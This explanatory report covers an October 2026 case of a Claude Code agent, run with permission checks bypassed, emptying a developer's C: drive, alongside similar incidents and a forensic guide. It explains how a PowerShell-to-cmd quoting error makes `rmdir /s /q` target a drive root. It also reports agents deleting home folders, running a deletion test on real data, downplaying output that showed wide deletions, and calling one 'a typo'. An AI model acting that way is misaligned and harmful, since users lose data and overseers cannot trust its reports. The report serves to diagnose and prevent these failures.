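# The October 2026 report that an AI agent deleted a user's Windows C: drive

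## What Zac Cook reported and what was added later

On 6 October 2026, Zac Cook, a software developer, wrote on the social network X that an AI agent had deleted the C: drive of his Windows computer. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files as well as write text. This one ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. Cook's daily backups to a separate storage device saved his data. According to press reports two days later, he had recovered about 98% of it.

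The accident was mild. It affected one person's computer, and most of the files were recovered within two days of the post. The story still reached Polish and Russian news sites. Cook's thread was short and did not establish the cause. Later reports added the name of the program, the disabled safety checks and the suspected faulty command, but they disagree on some points.

### How an agent comes to run a command

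A language model produces only text, so it needs a second program to turn some of that text into actions on a computer. Claude Code is Anthropic's program for letting a Claude model read files, edit them and run commands on the user's machine. The user types a task, and Claude Code sends it to the model with a list of the available tools. If the model responds with a command, Claude Code checks it against the permission settings and then passes it to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. On Windows the shell is usually PowerShell or the older cmd. Claude Code sends the command's output back to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This repeats until the model responds without calling another tool, which can take hours on a large programming job.

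In cmd, `rmdir build` removes a folder named "build" if it is empty. With an extra switch, the command removes the folder and everything in it. A shell runs the command the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. The command normally runs with the rights of the logged-in user, so an agent on Cook's account could delete almost anything that Cook could delete by hand.

An agent's permission mode determines which of its actions need approval, and from whom or what. Claude Code's modes include one that asks the user, auto mode, and bypass mode. In auto mode, a second model (the classifier) allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Bypass mode, which users start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, skips the permission prompts.

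### What sits on C: and what sat on the NAS

Windows labels drives with letters. Early PCs used A and B for floppy disks and C for the first hard disk, and Windows still normally installs itself on C:. A typical C: drive holds Windows, the installed programs, and a folder for each user with that person's desktop, documents, downloads and program settings. All of these are inside the root directory, the top folder, written `C:\`. On a laptop with a single drive, C: holds nearly everything the owner has on the machine.

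C: is a partition, a section of a disk that Windows treats as one unit of storage, rather than a physical disk. The same disk usually has a few small hidden partitions that the computer needs for starting up and for repairs. People use "drive", "disk" and "partition" interchangeably in conversation, which causes some confusion in the reporting on this case.

Cook's backups went to a NAS (network-attached storage) made by Synology. A NAS is a separate box of disks that computers reach over the local network, so emptying C: did not remove the backups.

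### From the thread to the press reports

In a thread of three posts on 6 October, Cook reported the deletion, credited daily Synology backups with saving his data, and said he should have had hooks blocking `rmdir` in certain directories. A hook is a script that the agent program runs at a fixed point, such as before each command, and that can block the command. Cook was therefore already faulting his own setup on the first day. His mention of `rmdir` suggests the kind of command involved, but he may not yet have known what went wrong.

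The next day, the outlet RuntimeWire noted that the thread had left out the command, the interface, the task, the permission settings and the extent of the loss. A Claude model can reach a user's files through Claude Code or another company's software, so the model's name alone does not show which program ran the command. Without the task, readers could not tell whether Cook had asked the agent to clean something up or the deletion was unprompted. Without the permission settings, they could not rule out that he had approved the command himself.

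News reports filled several of the gaps on 8 October. Bliźniuk (2026), in *Claude skasował cały dysk programisty. Anthropic ma dla niego jedną poradę* ("Claude deleted a programmer's whole disk. Anthropic has one piece of advice for him"), reported on the Polish technology site Instalki.pl that Cook had been using Claude Code and had started it with the bypass flag so that it would not keep asking for confirmation. About four hours later, the Russian tabloid Life.ru published *«Это же безумие»: Нейросеть самостоятельно удалила жёсткий диск разработчика* (2026) ("'This is madness': a neural network deleted a developer's hard disk on its own"), which also said that Cook ran Claude Code without constant confirmation. Life.ru added that he was used to leaving the agent at work for many hours at a stretch and had not run into such a problem before.

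In Bliźniuk's account, Cook ran without the standard protections because he found them too burdensome and felt treated like a child. Bliźniuk cites Anthropic's own data showing that users run a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the checks off. Cook accepted part of the blame and compared the present AI industry to a free-for-all, but he also said the makers should build in a permanent hard stop against deleting an entire operating system. This demand is narrow, and it is consistent to want no prompts for the thousands of ordinary commands in a long session but a fixed refusal for a command that would empty the drive.

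Both articles report that about 98% of the data was recovered, and mention a malformed PowerShell command as the suspected trigger. Bliźniuk attributes this explanation to Anthropic, while Life.ru presents it as Cook's own preliminary estimate. A finding by Anthropic would suggest that the company had examined the session, whereas a preliminary estimate by Cook may be little more than an informed guess. Life.ru's version seems safer, because the only Anthropic employee named in either article is Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, and his reported reply concerns permission settings, not command syntax. Neither article quotes the command, so the cause remains a suspicion.

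The two articles are also less independent than they may look. Bliźniuk credits Reddit and another site, MADRobot, as his sources, and Life.ru works from Cook's posts on X. Where the articles agree, they may both be repeating the same few remarks by Cook. Their agreement is decent evidence of what he wrote, but it adds no evidence of what happened on his computer, because he is the only witness in either article.

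Life.ru reports that Cook later added restrictions meant to forbid the AI from deleting particular folders, which is roughly the safeguard he had wished for in his first thread. The article does not specify whether he used hooks or some other method.

### Cherny's reply

Cherny answered Cook on X. Both articles paraphrase his reply in their text, with different emphasis. In Bliźniuk's version, Cherny explained a product decision, saying the case illustrates very well why the developers introduced auto mode and made it the default for users on the higher plans. In Life.ru's version, he advised Cook to use auto mode and thought it very likely that this protection would have prevented the deletion. The words "very likely" are important to that prediction, but they come from a Russian paraphrase of an English post. Whether auto mode would have stopped the command depends on what the command was.

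The default that Cherny referred to was recent. In a weblog post dated 8 August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic would switch new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode from 14 August. Cook posted less than eight weeks later. If he was on one of those plans, a new session would have started in auto mode unless he chose otherwise, for example by starting Claude Code with the bypass flag. Cherny was also recommending what his own colleagues did. When Willison asked Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team how Anthropic ran the tool safely in-house, they replied that "almost every single person uses auto mode".

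### What "deleted my C: drive" can mean

The later reports did least to clarify RuntimeWire's last item, the extent of the loss. Bliźniuk refers to a whole disk in his headline, the system partition in his opening lines and the contents of C: further down. Life.ru refers to a "hard disk" in its headline and the contents of drive C in the text. These are different kinds of damage, and reports from users of other AI agents show how easily people confuse them.

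On the mildest reading, the agent deleted files but left the C: partition in place. Windows may then keep running, because it normally blocks ordinary accounts from deleting its system files. The user's personal folders have no such protection, and they may well be the worst loss for the owner, since anyone can download Windows again. The thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, on the support forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, probably describes a deletion of this kind. The user who posted it wrote of "nuking an entire operating system", but traced the trouble to the agent's decision that a build folder might not have been fully cleared, and clearing a folder deletes files without erasing the partition.

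Erasing the partition by formatting it takes different commands from deleting folders, so the distinction matters for working out what the agent ran. Formatting replaces the drive's file system with an empty one, and everything on the drive, including Windows, disappears from view at once. Users cannot always tell from the result which operation took place. Another Cursor user started a thread titled *The cursor completely formatted my C drive*. The reply raised the possibility of a text-encoding bug on Russian-language Windows, which could turn a command to delete one folder into a command to delete the root of the drive. The user may therefore have written "formatted" to describe how the drive looked afterwards.

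Deleting even some of the system files can leave a computer unable to start, though the failure may not appear until hours later. In *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user who was away from home asked an agent on his home computer for some files, and the agent answered that the folder was empty. He assumed a glitch and boarded his flight. The computer was evidently still working well enough to receive and answer his messages. When he got home five hours later, Windows crashed as soon as he tried to log in, and after a restart his four screens showed only a black background. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, described a faster failure. The computer froze during the deletion, and the user had to restart it and then reinstall the motherboard's firmware, the software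 that starts a computer before Windows loads.

Cook's case most likely involved removed files. Both articles describe the contents of C: as gone, and his remark about `rmdir` fits a command that deletes folders. The suspected PowerShell error, which Bliźniuk connects with a clean-up command, also fits. Bliźniuk does write that the contents vanished in a fraction of a second, but deleting a full system drive file by file takes much longer, so this is probably a figure of speech. Neither article mentions whether Windows still started afterwards or whether Cook had to reinstall it.

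The 98% figure measures how good the backups were, since Bliźniuk credits the recovery to the nightly copies on the NAS. It does not show how much of the drive survived the deletion. Neither article specifies whether the figure counts files or gigabytes, or whether it covers the whole drive or only Cook's own work. The missing 2% could be whatever he had changed since the last nightly copy, or folders that the backup never included.

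## How one command can empty a Windows drive

Developers and coding agents routinely delete folders, mostly old builds and temporary files. Windows has two ordinary commands for this, one in cmd and one in PowerShell. Either will empty a drive if it is given the root directory. Nobody has published the command that ran on Cook's computer, but several other users who lost files to an agent in 2026 did publish theirs. Their cases show how a small clean-up can delete far more than intended.

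### What the deletion commands do

The cmd command for deleting a folder is `rmdir`, or `rd` for short. The `/s` switch makes it delete a folder along with its contents, and Microsoft documents a second switch, `/q` ("quiet"), which suppresses the confirmation prompt that `/s` otherwise triggers. An agent has good reason to add `/q`, since a command waiting for a keypress would stall an unattended session.

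The PowerShell command is `Remove-Item`. Its `-Recurse` option corresponds to `/s`, and `-Force` extends the deletion to hidden and read-only files. According to Microsoft's *Remove-Item*, PowerShell prompts for confirmation if the command targets a non-empty folder and omits `-Recurse`. With `-Recurse` it does not prompt, so no quiet switch is necessary. A user can list files to spare with `-Exclude`, but combined with `-Recurse` this protects only files at the top level. PowerShell deletes matching files further down along with their parent folder.

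PowerShell also accepts `rmdir`, `rd`, `rm` and `del` as other names for `Remove-Item`, but it doesn't accept cmd's switches with them, so `rmdir /s /q build` works in cmd and produces an error in PowerShell. An agent can still use the cmd form by having PowerShell start cmd and pass it the command, which causes much of the trouble described below. Because `rmdir` works in both shells, Cook's remark about blocking it doesn't show which of the two commands his agent ran.

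`rmdir` and `Remove-Item` don't use the Recycle Bin, which is part of File Explorer, the graphical file manager. When a user deletes a file in File Explorer, the program normally moves it to a hidden folder on the same drive and records its original location. The two commands instead remove the file's entry from the file system directly. A deletion that starts at the root directory may also erase the hidden folder, including whatever was already in the bin.

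Even so, these commands rarely clear a running system drive completely. Microsoft notes that even `-Force` "can't override security restrictions", so an agent without administrator rights cannot delete most Windows system files or most of what is in Program Files. Windows also blocks the deletion of many files that a running program has open, including the program's own main file. The `rmdir` command cannot delete the folder the shell is working in, although it can delete what is inside.

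The damage in real cases fits these limits fairly well. The user who started *The cursor completely formatted my C drive* first wrote that only his project folder was left, then found that both Program Files folders had survived. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, described losing most of a D: drive. The running copy of Cursor, the agent's working folder and some program files belonging to Python projects remained. *On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion*, by a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes a worse case, in which the deletion reached the root of C: and Program Files. Windows still started, but many of its functions and many installed programs no longer worked.

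Administrator rights widen the damage. The thread *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* describes a deletion on a Windows server where Cursor's agent ran as administrator. The deletion destroyed live websites, broke encryption keys, damaged browsers and removed about 250 GB.

A user is unlikely to notice in time. Aleksey_Nm's Windows journal of file changes shows about 210,000 deletions in roughly 40 seconds. The command displays a message only when it fails to delete a file. One participant in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had asked Codex to remove unneeded files from a project. He or she realised that it was deleting files across the whole C: drive only when "permission denied" errors began to appear, after it had already been deleting unprotected files for a while.

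### How a backslash becomes a drive

Suppose an agent is working in `C:\work` and wants to remove a temporary folder, `C:\work\tmp`. It sends PowerShell this line:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\work\tmp\""
```

This command is an example. Press reports mention a suspected PowerShell error in Cook's case, but nobody has shown that his agent ran a similar command.

`cmd /c` starts cmd, runs one command, and closes cmd again. The outer quotation marks keep the deletion command together when it is passed to cmd. The inner pair keeps the path from being split at any spaces. A quotation mark inside quoted text needs a sign that it does not end the text. Bash (the usual Linux shell) and many programming languages use a backslash for this, so a model's training data contains a huge amount of code with `\"`.

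PowerShell does not recognise the backslash as an escape character, according to Microsoft's *about_Parsing*. Microsoft's *about_Quoting_Rules* gives two ways to include a double quotation mark in a double-quoted string, either putting a backtick before the mark or typing the mark twice.

PowerShell therefore starts a string at the first quotation mark, treats the backslash as an ordinary character, and ends the string at the very next quotation mark, which the agent intended as the opening mark of the path. The string contains:

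```
rmdir /s /q \
```

The remaining characters, `C:\work\tmp\""`, are now outside the string. PowerShell reads them as a separate argument, or piece of input, for the program it is about to start. The two quotation marks at the end enclose nothing and are dropped, so this argument is `C:\work\tmp\`, with a stray backslash at the end. When an argument opens with a quotation mark, PowerShell treats any text directly after the closing quotation mark as a new argument, though Microsoft's parsing page does not state this explicitly.

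The next step is in the documentation. PowerShell joins the arguments into one line with a space between them. It also puts quotation marks back around an argument that contains spaces, so cmd receives:

```
/c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\work\tmp\
```

cmd has its own rule for text after `/c`. If the text begins with a quotation mark, cmd usually removes that mark and the last one on the line, and keeps everything else. This is what it then runs:

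```
rmdir /s /q \ C:\work\tmp\
```

The command now has two paths instead of one, and the first is a lone backslash. Microsoft's syntax line for `rd` shows a single path, but the command accepts several, and *Built-in commands*, a handbook chapter on Windows batch scripts, gives `rd Dir1 Dir2` as an example. Microsoft explains that a path beginning with a backslash starts at the root directory, regardless of the current directory, so a lone backslash means the root directory itself. `/s` extends the deletion to everything below it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt.

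The backslash has no drive letter in front of it, so it refers to the shell's current drive. If an agent working in a folder on C: tried to clear a folder on D:, it would empty C: instead. The damage may therefore be on a different drive from the one named in the command.

Installing PowerShell 7.3 does not fix the problem. All versions of PowerShell treat a backslash inside a string the same way. Version 7.3 changed how arguments containing quotation marks reach other programs, but Microsoft lists `cmd.exe` among the exceptions that keep the older method. The exception dates from JamesWTruher (2021), *Add a Windows mode for native commands*, a change to PowerShell's source code that aimed to make versions 5 and 7 behave consistently. An experimental version without the exception had broken existing scripts, as the bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd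 /c calls with embedded double quotes* records.

PowerShell versions differ in how they handle the backslash just before the closing quotation mark. eryksun (2020) pointed out on Python's bug tracker that PowerShell 5 leaves it single when it rebuilds the line, while PowerShell 6 doubles it. In newer versions, cmd would therefore receive `\\` where the example above has `\`. Two backslashes normally introduce the name of another computer on the network, and Microsoft's page on `rd` does not cover a pair with nothing after it. The derivation is firm for Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, but it would need to be tested on newer versions, preferably on a machine with no data on it.

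With backticks, the same command does what the agent wanted:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q `"C:\work\tmp`""
```

Using `Remove-Item` in PowerShell avoids the second shell. Its `-LiteralPath` option doesn't treat any character in the path as a wildcard, but it offers no protection if the path is wrong.

### Drives lost to this quoting error

The best-known case dates from February 2026. A Reddit user asked Codex, running the model GPT-5.3, for a PowerShell script to remove Python's `pycache` folders, which hold temporary files that Python can recreate. The script called `rmdir` through cmd and put backslashes before the inner quotation marks. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) reports that the path was reduced to a single backslash and that the user lost the contents of the F: drive, including project files and data from Docker, a program for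 running software in isolated packages. The user recovered some of it from backups. Herter's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* (2026) gives the same explanation. Both articles rely on the same Reddit post, but the explanation agrees with Microsoft's documentation, which makes it more convincing.

The accident on the production server followed in May. The user had typed only "sync" to update a code repository. According to his reconstruction from Cursor's logs, the agent hit a file permissions problem and tried to remove a folder by sending `cmd /c "rd /s /q \"<path>\""` from PowerShell. Cursor's staff asked him for the exact command and said their engineers knew of this class of problem, but they did not confirm the cause of his loss in the thread.

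In Aleksey_Nm's case they came much closer. On 28 July a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, finished converting some Excel files and wanted to remove its temporary folder. It ran:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

A member of Cursor's staff agreed with Aleksey_Nm's diagnosis and wrote that this quoting can collapse so that the deletion resolves to the root of the drive. Aleksey_Nm also blames the shell's working folder, which was the folder being deleted. That part of his explanation seems unnecessary, because the lone backslash would have pointed to the root of D: from any folder on that drive. The working folder does explain why the temporary folder, the only thing the agent meant to remove, was still there afterwards.

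The agent mistook the error code and the leftover folder for signs of an ordinary failed clean-up, although the error messages listed paths far outside the project, such as `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`. The owner of the production server describes a similar case, in which the agent received output showing deletions in the web server's folder but played them down in its reasoning and carried on working.

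The Antigravity user whose C: drive disappeared on 21 July had given the agent a seemingly safe instruction to stop the process, delete the working folders created in that session, and start again. *CRITICAL BUG* gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which is what remains of the example above without its second path. The command comes from the agent's own apology after the event. The agent claimed to have reviewed the log, but a model can produce a plausible explanation without checking anything, and nobody from Google confirmed this one in the thread. The quoting error is a likely cause, but an empty path variable could have produced the same command.

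Another Codex report shows why the form of a command is not enough to establish what happened. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, the agent tried to delete a small test folder by running `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""` through PowerShell. The command ran for about 14 seconds before it timed out, and almost everything in the project folder on E: was gone. The user suspected that the path was lost before it reached `rmdir`, which then deleted from the current folder instead. By the steps set out above, the command should have targeted the root of E:, but the post does not mention the rest of that drive. The timeout may have stopped a larger deletion. OpenAI's staff passed the report on for investigation without naming a cause.

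Codex can easily run into this problem because its Windows app runs commands in PowerShell by default, according to OpenAI's documentation. The accidents involved models from different companies: Codex used an OpenAI model, Aleksey_Nm's subagent used Grok 4.5, and the server's agent used Cursor's Composer 2.0. All three produced the same few characters, so the cause seems more likely to be a pattern learned from code in other languages than a defect in any one model.

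### A path that looked misplaced

Correct quoting does not help if the model misidentifies the folder. Windows users can install Unix-style shells, such as the one that comes with the version-control program Git. These shells write `C:\Users` as `/c/Users`, and both paths lead to the same folder.

In August 2026 a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to make a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the model was working in a Unix-style shell and expected a path beginning with `C:\Users\`. When it saw `/c/Users/` instead, it apparently concluded that this was a backup it had put in the wrong place. It ran `rm -rf`, the Unix counterpart of `rmdir /s /q`, on `/c/Users/` followed by the user's name, then commented, "Sorry, typo." The folder was the user's real profile, which held the desktop, documents and program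 settings.

"Typo" is a poor description of the mistake, since the command contained no misspelling and ran exactly as written. The user wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", but the published command covers only the profile folder. The account of the model's confusion is the outlet's interpretation of a Reddit post, and it includes the word "seemed". The evidence for the command itself is stronger, and it rules out the quoting error because the full path was passed intact.

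### Variables and the home directory

Scripts usually store some paths under names, called variables, and use those names in commands. The shell fills in the value when the command runs, so a line that deletes a temporary folder can delete something else if the value changes.

The variable `HOME` is especially risky because it normally holds the path of the user's personal folder. On 16 July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most commonly when the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on a program) or automatic review of its actions. In these cases, he said, the model tried to change `HOME` to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real `HOME` by mistake. Techzine's report on the same statement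 mentions developers who had lost whole production databases as well as files.

Pointing `HOME` at an empty temporary folder is a common and sensible way to run a test without touching the user's real settings, which many programs keep in the home folder. Afterwards the script deletes the temporary folder. But if the change to `HOME` has not taken effect, or applied only to an earlier command, `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home folder. OpenAI gave no command and no figures for the losses. Its explanation still deserves more weight than most in this area because the company investigated the reports, though the words "most commonly" allow for other causes.

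PowerShell has a built-in variable, `$HOME`, which holds the path to the user's personal folder and which an ordinary assignment cannot change. PowerShell ignores case in variable names, so a script that tries to set `$home` to a temporary folder gets an error and, by default, continues with the next line. If that line is `Remove-Item $home -Recurse -Force`, it deletes the user's personal folder. Sottiaux did not say whether any of the reported deletions happened this way.

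An empty variable can be even worse. PowerShell replaces a variable inside double quotation marks with its value before it runs the command, and an unset variable normally has no value. If `$dir` is unset, `Remove-Item "$dir\*" -Recurse -Force` becomes a command to delete `\*`, which is everything in the root directory of the current drive. This mistake would also fit the vague description of Cook's command as a malformed line of PowerShell.

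The loss of 700 GB in August 2026 also involved the home directory. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of agents filling the folder `/tmp`, where Unix-type systems keep temporary files. Guillemot (2026) writes in *Bad news* that he asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable to build a mechanism that would give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and clear it up later. He told Fable that the resulting script was too complicated, and Fable started a critical review of the design, which he had not requested. The review set off Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the system switched him to a less capable model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.

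Opus 4.8 identified a real risk that a symbolic link in `/tmp`, a file system entry that redirects to another location, could cause a deletion to remove files outside that directory. The model wrote a "safe" deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`. To show that the script would reject any other location, the model ran it on the home directory, and the script deleted it. Guillemot was left with `/tmp`, which still held the unwanted files, and the logs of the agents' sessions.

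Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB, including a week's work, and attributes it to a "variable collision". The term usually means that two parts of a program use the same name for different things, so one overwrites the other's value. This could explain why the check failed, but not why the test used the real home directory, when an empty folder anywhere outside `/tmp` would have worked just as well. Guillemot's first-hand account emphasizes the choice of directory. Tom's Hardware also suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, which is possible, though a stronger model might have chosen the same test.

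### A junction that led out of a test copy

Windows has its own kind of link between folders, called a junction. It looks and behaves like an ordinary folder, but its contents are stored elsewhere on the computer. Developers use junctions to avoid keeping several copies of the same large folder. For example, a test copy of a project might contain a junction to the real data so that the tests can use it.

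When deleting a folder that contains a junction, a program that handles junctions correctly removes the junction without touching the files it leads to. A program that treats the junction as an ordinary folder deletes those files too, and they are the originals. Someone reading the command can't tell from the path that the originals are at risk, because it names only the test copy.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code "allegedly" deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. According to claudenews (2026), in *When an AI agent gets filesystem access*, the task was to delete a test environment containing junctions that led to live data. This short commentary on other people's reports is weak evidence by itself,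 but its description fits the cause SC Media UK gives.

Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"), reports that the project files were lost along with data that could have helped to undo the changes, so the number of files understates the loss. Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *'I broke something'* that the story began on Reddit. The explanation still rests on what the user posted, so the four outlets that repeated the story do not count as four confirmations.

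This deletion removed fewer than 500 files a second, about a tenth of the rate on Aleksey_Nm's computer. In a minute and three quarters, a person who was watching and understood what was happening could stop it.

### A path damaged by text encoding

The Cursor user on Russian-language Windows had downloaded a web project and told the agent to study it and start it. He had not asked it to delete anything. The agent reported errors and kept working on them. The user first noticed that the project folder was empty, then that his desktop was black and his programs would no longer open. Auto-run, the Cursor setting that lets the agent run commands without asking, was on. He thought the setting might have carried over from his MacBook.

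Cursor's staff gave the general explanation that the agent can run destructive commands such as `rmdir /s /q` in the terminal. They also pointed to a specific bug in the handling of UTF-8 in PowerShell scripts, which could widen a deletion to the drive's root. UTF-8 is the standard way of storing text as bytes, but older Windows programs often use other encodings. If one program writes a path in UTF-8 and another reads it in a different encoding, some letters in the path can change.

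When PowerShell misreads a script's encoding, Russian letters can turn into punctuation that it acts on. Windows PowerShell 5.1 reads a script in the computer's older encoding unless the file has a marker identifying it as UTF-8. In the older Russian encoding, the two UTF-8 bytes for the letter Д appear as Р followed by a curly closing quotation mark. According to Microsoft's quoting rules, PowerShell treats curly quotation marks like straight ones, so a folder name beginning with Д can end a quoted path partway through. Most accidents of this sort would only stop the script with an error. Cursor's staff did not explain how their bug reached the root directory, and they may have meant a different mechanism.

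The staff suggested the encoding bug as a possible cause and said that later versions had fixed it. The user then sent them the session transcript, which should contain the commands, and they passed it on for analysis. The thread ends without a result. The encoding bug may therefore have caused this loss, but the evidence is weaker than in the quoting cases, where users recovered the commands.

### Narrow intention, wide deletion

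In all these cases, the command targeted far more than intended. The agents were trying to remove a cache, a temporary folder, a misplaced backup or a test copy, and Guillemot's agent ran a test that was supposed to delete nothing. None of the accounts suggests that an agent set out to empty a drive.

The deletion expanded beyond its intended target at different points in these cases, which affects who could have noticed it. Anyone who read the Opus 5 command before it ran could have seen that it named the user's whole profile. Reading Aleksey_Nm's command would have helped much less, because it names a small temporary folder, and the root directory appears only after two programs have each applied their own rules for quotation marks. Whether a command containing `$HOME` is harmless or disastrous depends on the variable's value, which the command doesn't show. With a junction, even the full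 path is correct, but a link on the disk leads out of the test copy. Telling a model to delete only temporary files would have changed little in most of these cases, because it was already trying to do that.

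## Establishing what deleted the files

Someone who writes that an agent deleted a drive is making four claims: the files are gone, a particular command removed them, the agent issued that command, and the fault lay with the model, the agent program, the shell or the user's settings. Each claim needs its own evidence. A photograph of an empty desktop is fair evidence that files are missing, but it doesn't show what removed them.

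In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user compared Cursor's logs and state databases with terminal recordings, process-monitor logs and his conversation with the agent. This sets a good standard because different parts of the system write these records, so an error in one would probably show up as a mismatch with another. Most people who report a loss have far fewer records to compare.

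### Which files are gone

First reports often overstate how much was deleted. In the "Sorry, typo" case, the Taiwanese technology site Kocpc found the exaggeration by checking the user's own screenshots. Intact files can also seem to vanish, for example when Windows signs a user in with a temporary profile and an empty desktop. The simplest check is to connect the disk to another computer and list its files.

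The NTFS change journal gives more detail. NTFS is the file system on nearly all Windows system drives, and its journal is a running list of files that programs have created, changed, renamed or deleted, with the times. It is normally active on C:. An administrator can export it to another drive:

```
fsutil usn readjournal C: csv > E:\journal.csv
```

A journal full of deletions rules out formatting, which would have replaced the journal. NTFS lists folders alphabetically, so if the journal shows that the top-level folders of C: were emptied in that order, a recursive command probably started at the root directory.

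The journal does not record which program deleted a file. When it reaches its size limit, typically about 32 MB, Windows discards the oldest entries. An entry is roughly 100 bytes, so the 210,000 deletions on Aleksey_Nm's computer would have filled about 20 MB. Deleting a million files could cause Windows to discard the entries for the first deletions, which are the most useful for finding where the deletion started.

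### Which command removed them

Windows can record commands in two main ways, both off by default. Turning them on after files are lost does not show which commands ran earlier.

PowerShell can keep its own record of commands through a feature called script block logging. Once a user enables it, PowerShell writes the text of each command or script it processes to the Windows event log as event 4104. This includes commands from other programs as well as those a person types, according to Microsoft's *about_Logging_Windows*. That page covers PowerShell 7, which also needs an administrator to run a registration script before any events appear. According to Microsoft, Windows PowerShell 5.1 has a separate setting and a separate log. TrustedSec, a security company, warns that an attacker who switches between the two versions splits the evidence across both logs. An agent can also do this unintentionally,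 so an investigator should search both.

The other record is event 4688, which Windows writes when a program starts if an administrator has turned on the Audit Process Creation policy. A second policy, also off by default, adds the command line, which is the text passed to the program as it starts. Without it, the event shows that cmd started but not what command it was given. Elastic, another security company, publishes a one-line command for each setting.

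Comparing the two records is most useful for checking for the quoting error described earlier. Event 4104 would contain the command that PowerShell received, with the agent's path intact, and event 4688 would contain the command that PowerShell rebuilt for cmd. If a lone backslash appears as a separate path only in the rebuilt command, the path changed between the two shells. `Remove-Item` is harder to trace through event 4688 because PowerShell runs it without starting another program.

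Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, can log deleted files and the program that deleted them if it is suitably configured. It was once a separate download, but Microsoft has now built it into Windows, where users can turn it on under Settings > System > Optional features > More Windows features.

All this logging creates a privacy risk, since commands can contain passwords. Microsoft recommends encrypting the entries if script block logging stays on for any purpose other than diagnosis.

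### Whether the agent issued it

The session transcript is the best evidence, and Claude Code keeps one by default. According to Anthropic, the transcripts are plain-text files in `%USERPROFILE%\.claude\projects`, inside the user's personal folder. They include everything that passes through a tool, such as commands, their output and the contents of files. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, also lists a timestamp, the working folder and the Claude Code version for each line. The working folder shows which drive a lone backslash would have pointed to.

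Searching the main file for `rmdir` may not be enough. Mintlify's guide to session storage shows that subagents have their own files in a subfolder, and a subagent issued the command in Aleksey_Nm's case. An agent may also write a clean-up script and run it several minutes later. The line that triggered the deletion then contains only the script's name, and the deletion command appears earlier, where the agent wrote the script.

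A transcript shows what the agent asked Claude Code to run, but it doesn't prove that this command removed the files. The times in the change journal can link the command to the deletions. If the agent issued a deletion command at 14:03:10 and thousands of files began to disappear a second later, the command was probably the cause. The transcript and the journal may use different time zones, so an investigator needs to convert the times before comparing them.

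Some users will have no transcript. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days unless the user raises the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting, and it doesn't save them at all if the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` is set. The bigger problem is that transcripts are stored in the user's personal folder, which is normally on C:, so an agent that empties the drive will probably delete the transcript too.

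A nightly backup would miss the command that deleted the files, because Claude Code writes it to the transcript just before they disappear, hours after the last copy. Setting `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to a folder on another drive before any accident gives the transcript a better chance of surviving, though it also moves the rest of Claude Code's configuration there.

### Saving the records

| Record | What it can show | On by default? | After a recursive deletion of C: |
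|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code transcript | The command the agent issued and its output | Yes, for 30 days | Probably lost, unless stored on another drive |
| NTFS change journal | Names of deleted files and times of deletion | Normally, on C: | Survives, but new activity overwrites it |
| PowerShell event 4104 | The text PowerShell processed | No | Usually survives |
| Process event 4688 | Which program started, what started it and, with a second setting, its command line | No | Usually survives |
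| Sysmon events | Programs started and, if configured, files deleted | No | Usually survives |

The event logs are also on C:, in `%SystemRoot%\System32\Winevt\Logs`, according to psmths's *EventID 4104*. They usually survive because ordinary accounts can't delete them and Windows keeps them open. Formatting the drive or doing a clean reinstallation of Windows destroys everything in the table that is stored on the drive. Many victims reinstall Windows before they look for the cause.

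The first step is to photograph the screen, which takes a few seconds, because the terminal window may hold the only remaining copy of the command. The next step is to turn the computer off. The agent in *CRITICAL BUG* told its user to do this at once, because Windows keeps writing temporary files to C: and can overwrite deleted data. In *The cursor completely formatted my C drive*, Cursor's staff similarly told the user to write nothing new to the disk.

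The advice is sound, but it helps less on modern solid-state drives. Windows uses a function called TRIM to mark blocks it no longer needs, and the drive can then erase them. The CyberSec Guru, a small security site, attributes a failed attempt to recover files after another agent accident to TRIM. A deleted transcript may therefore be unrecoverable within minutes, whatever the owner does.

With the computer off, the owner can connect the disk to another machine, make a full copy of it and search the copy for transcripts, event logs and the journal. Anyone who publishes a transcript should remove passwords and keys first.

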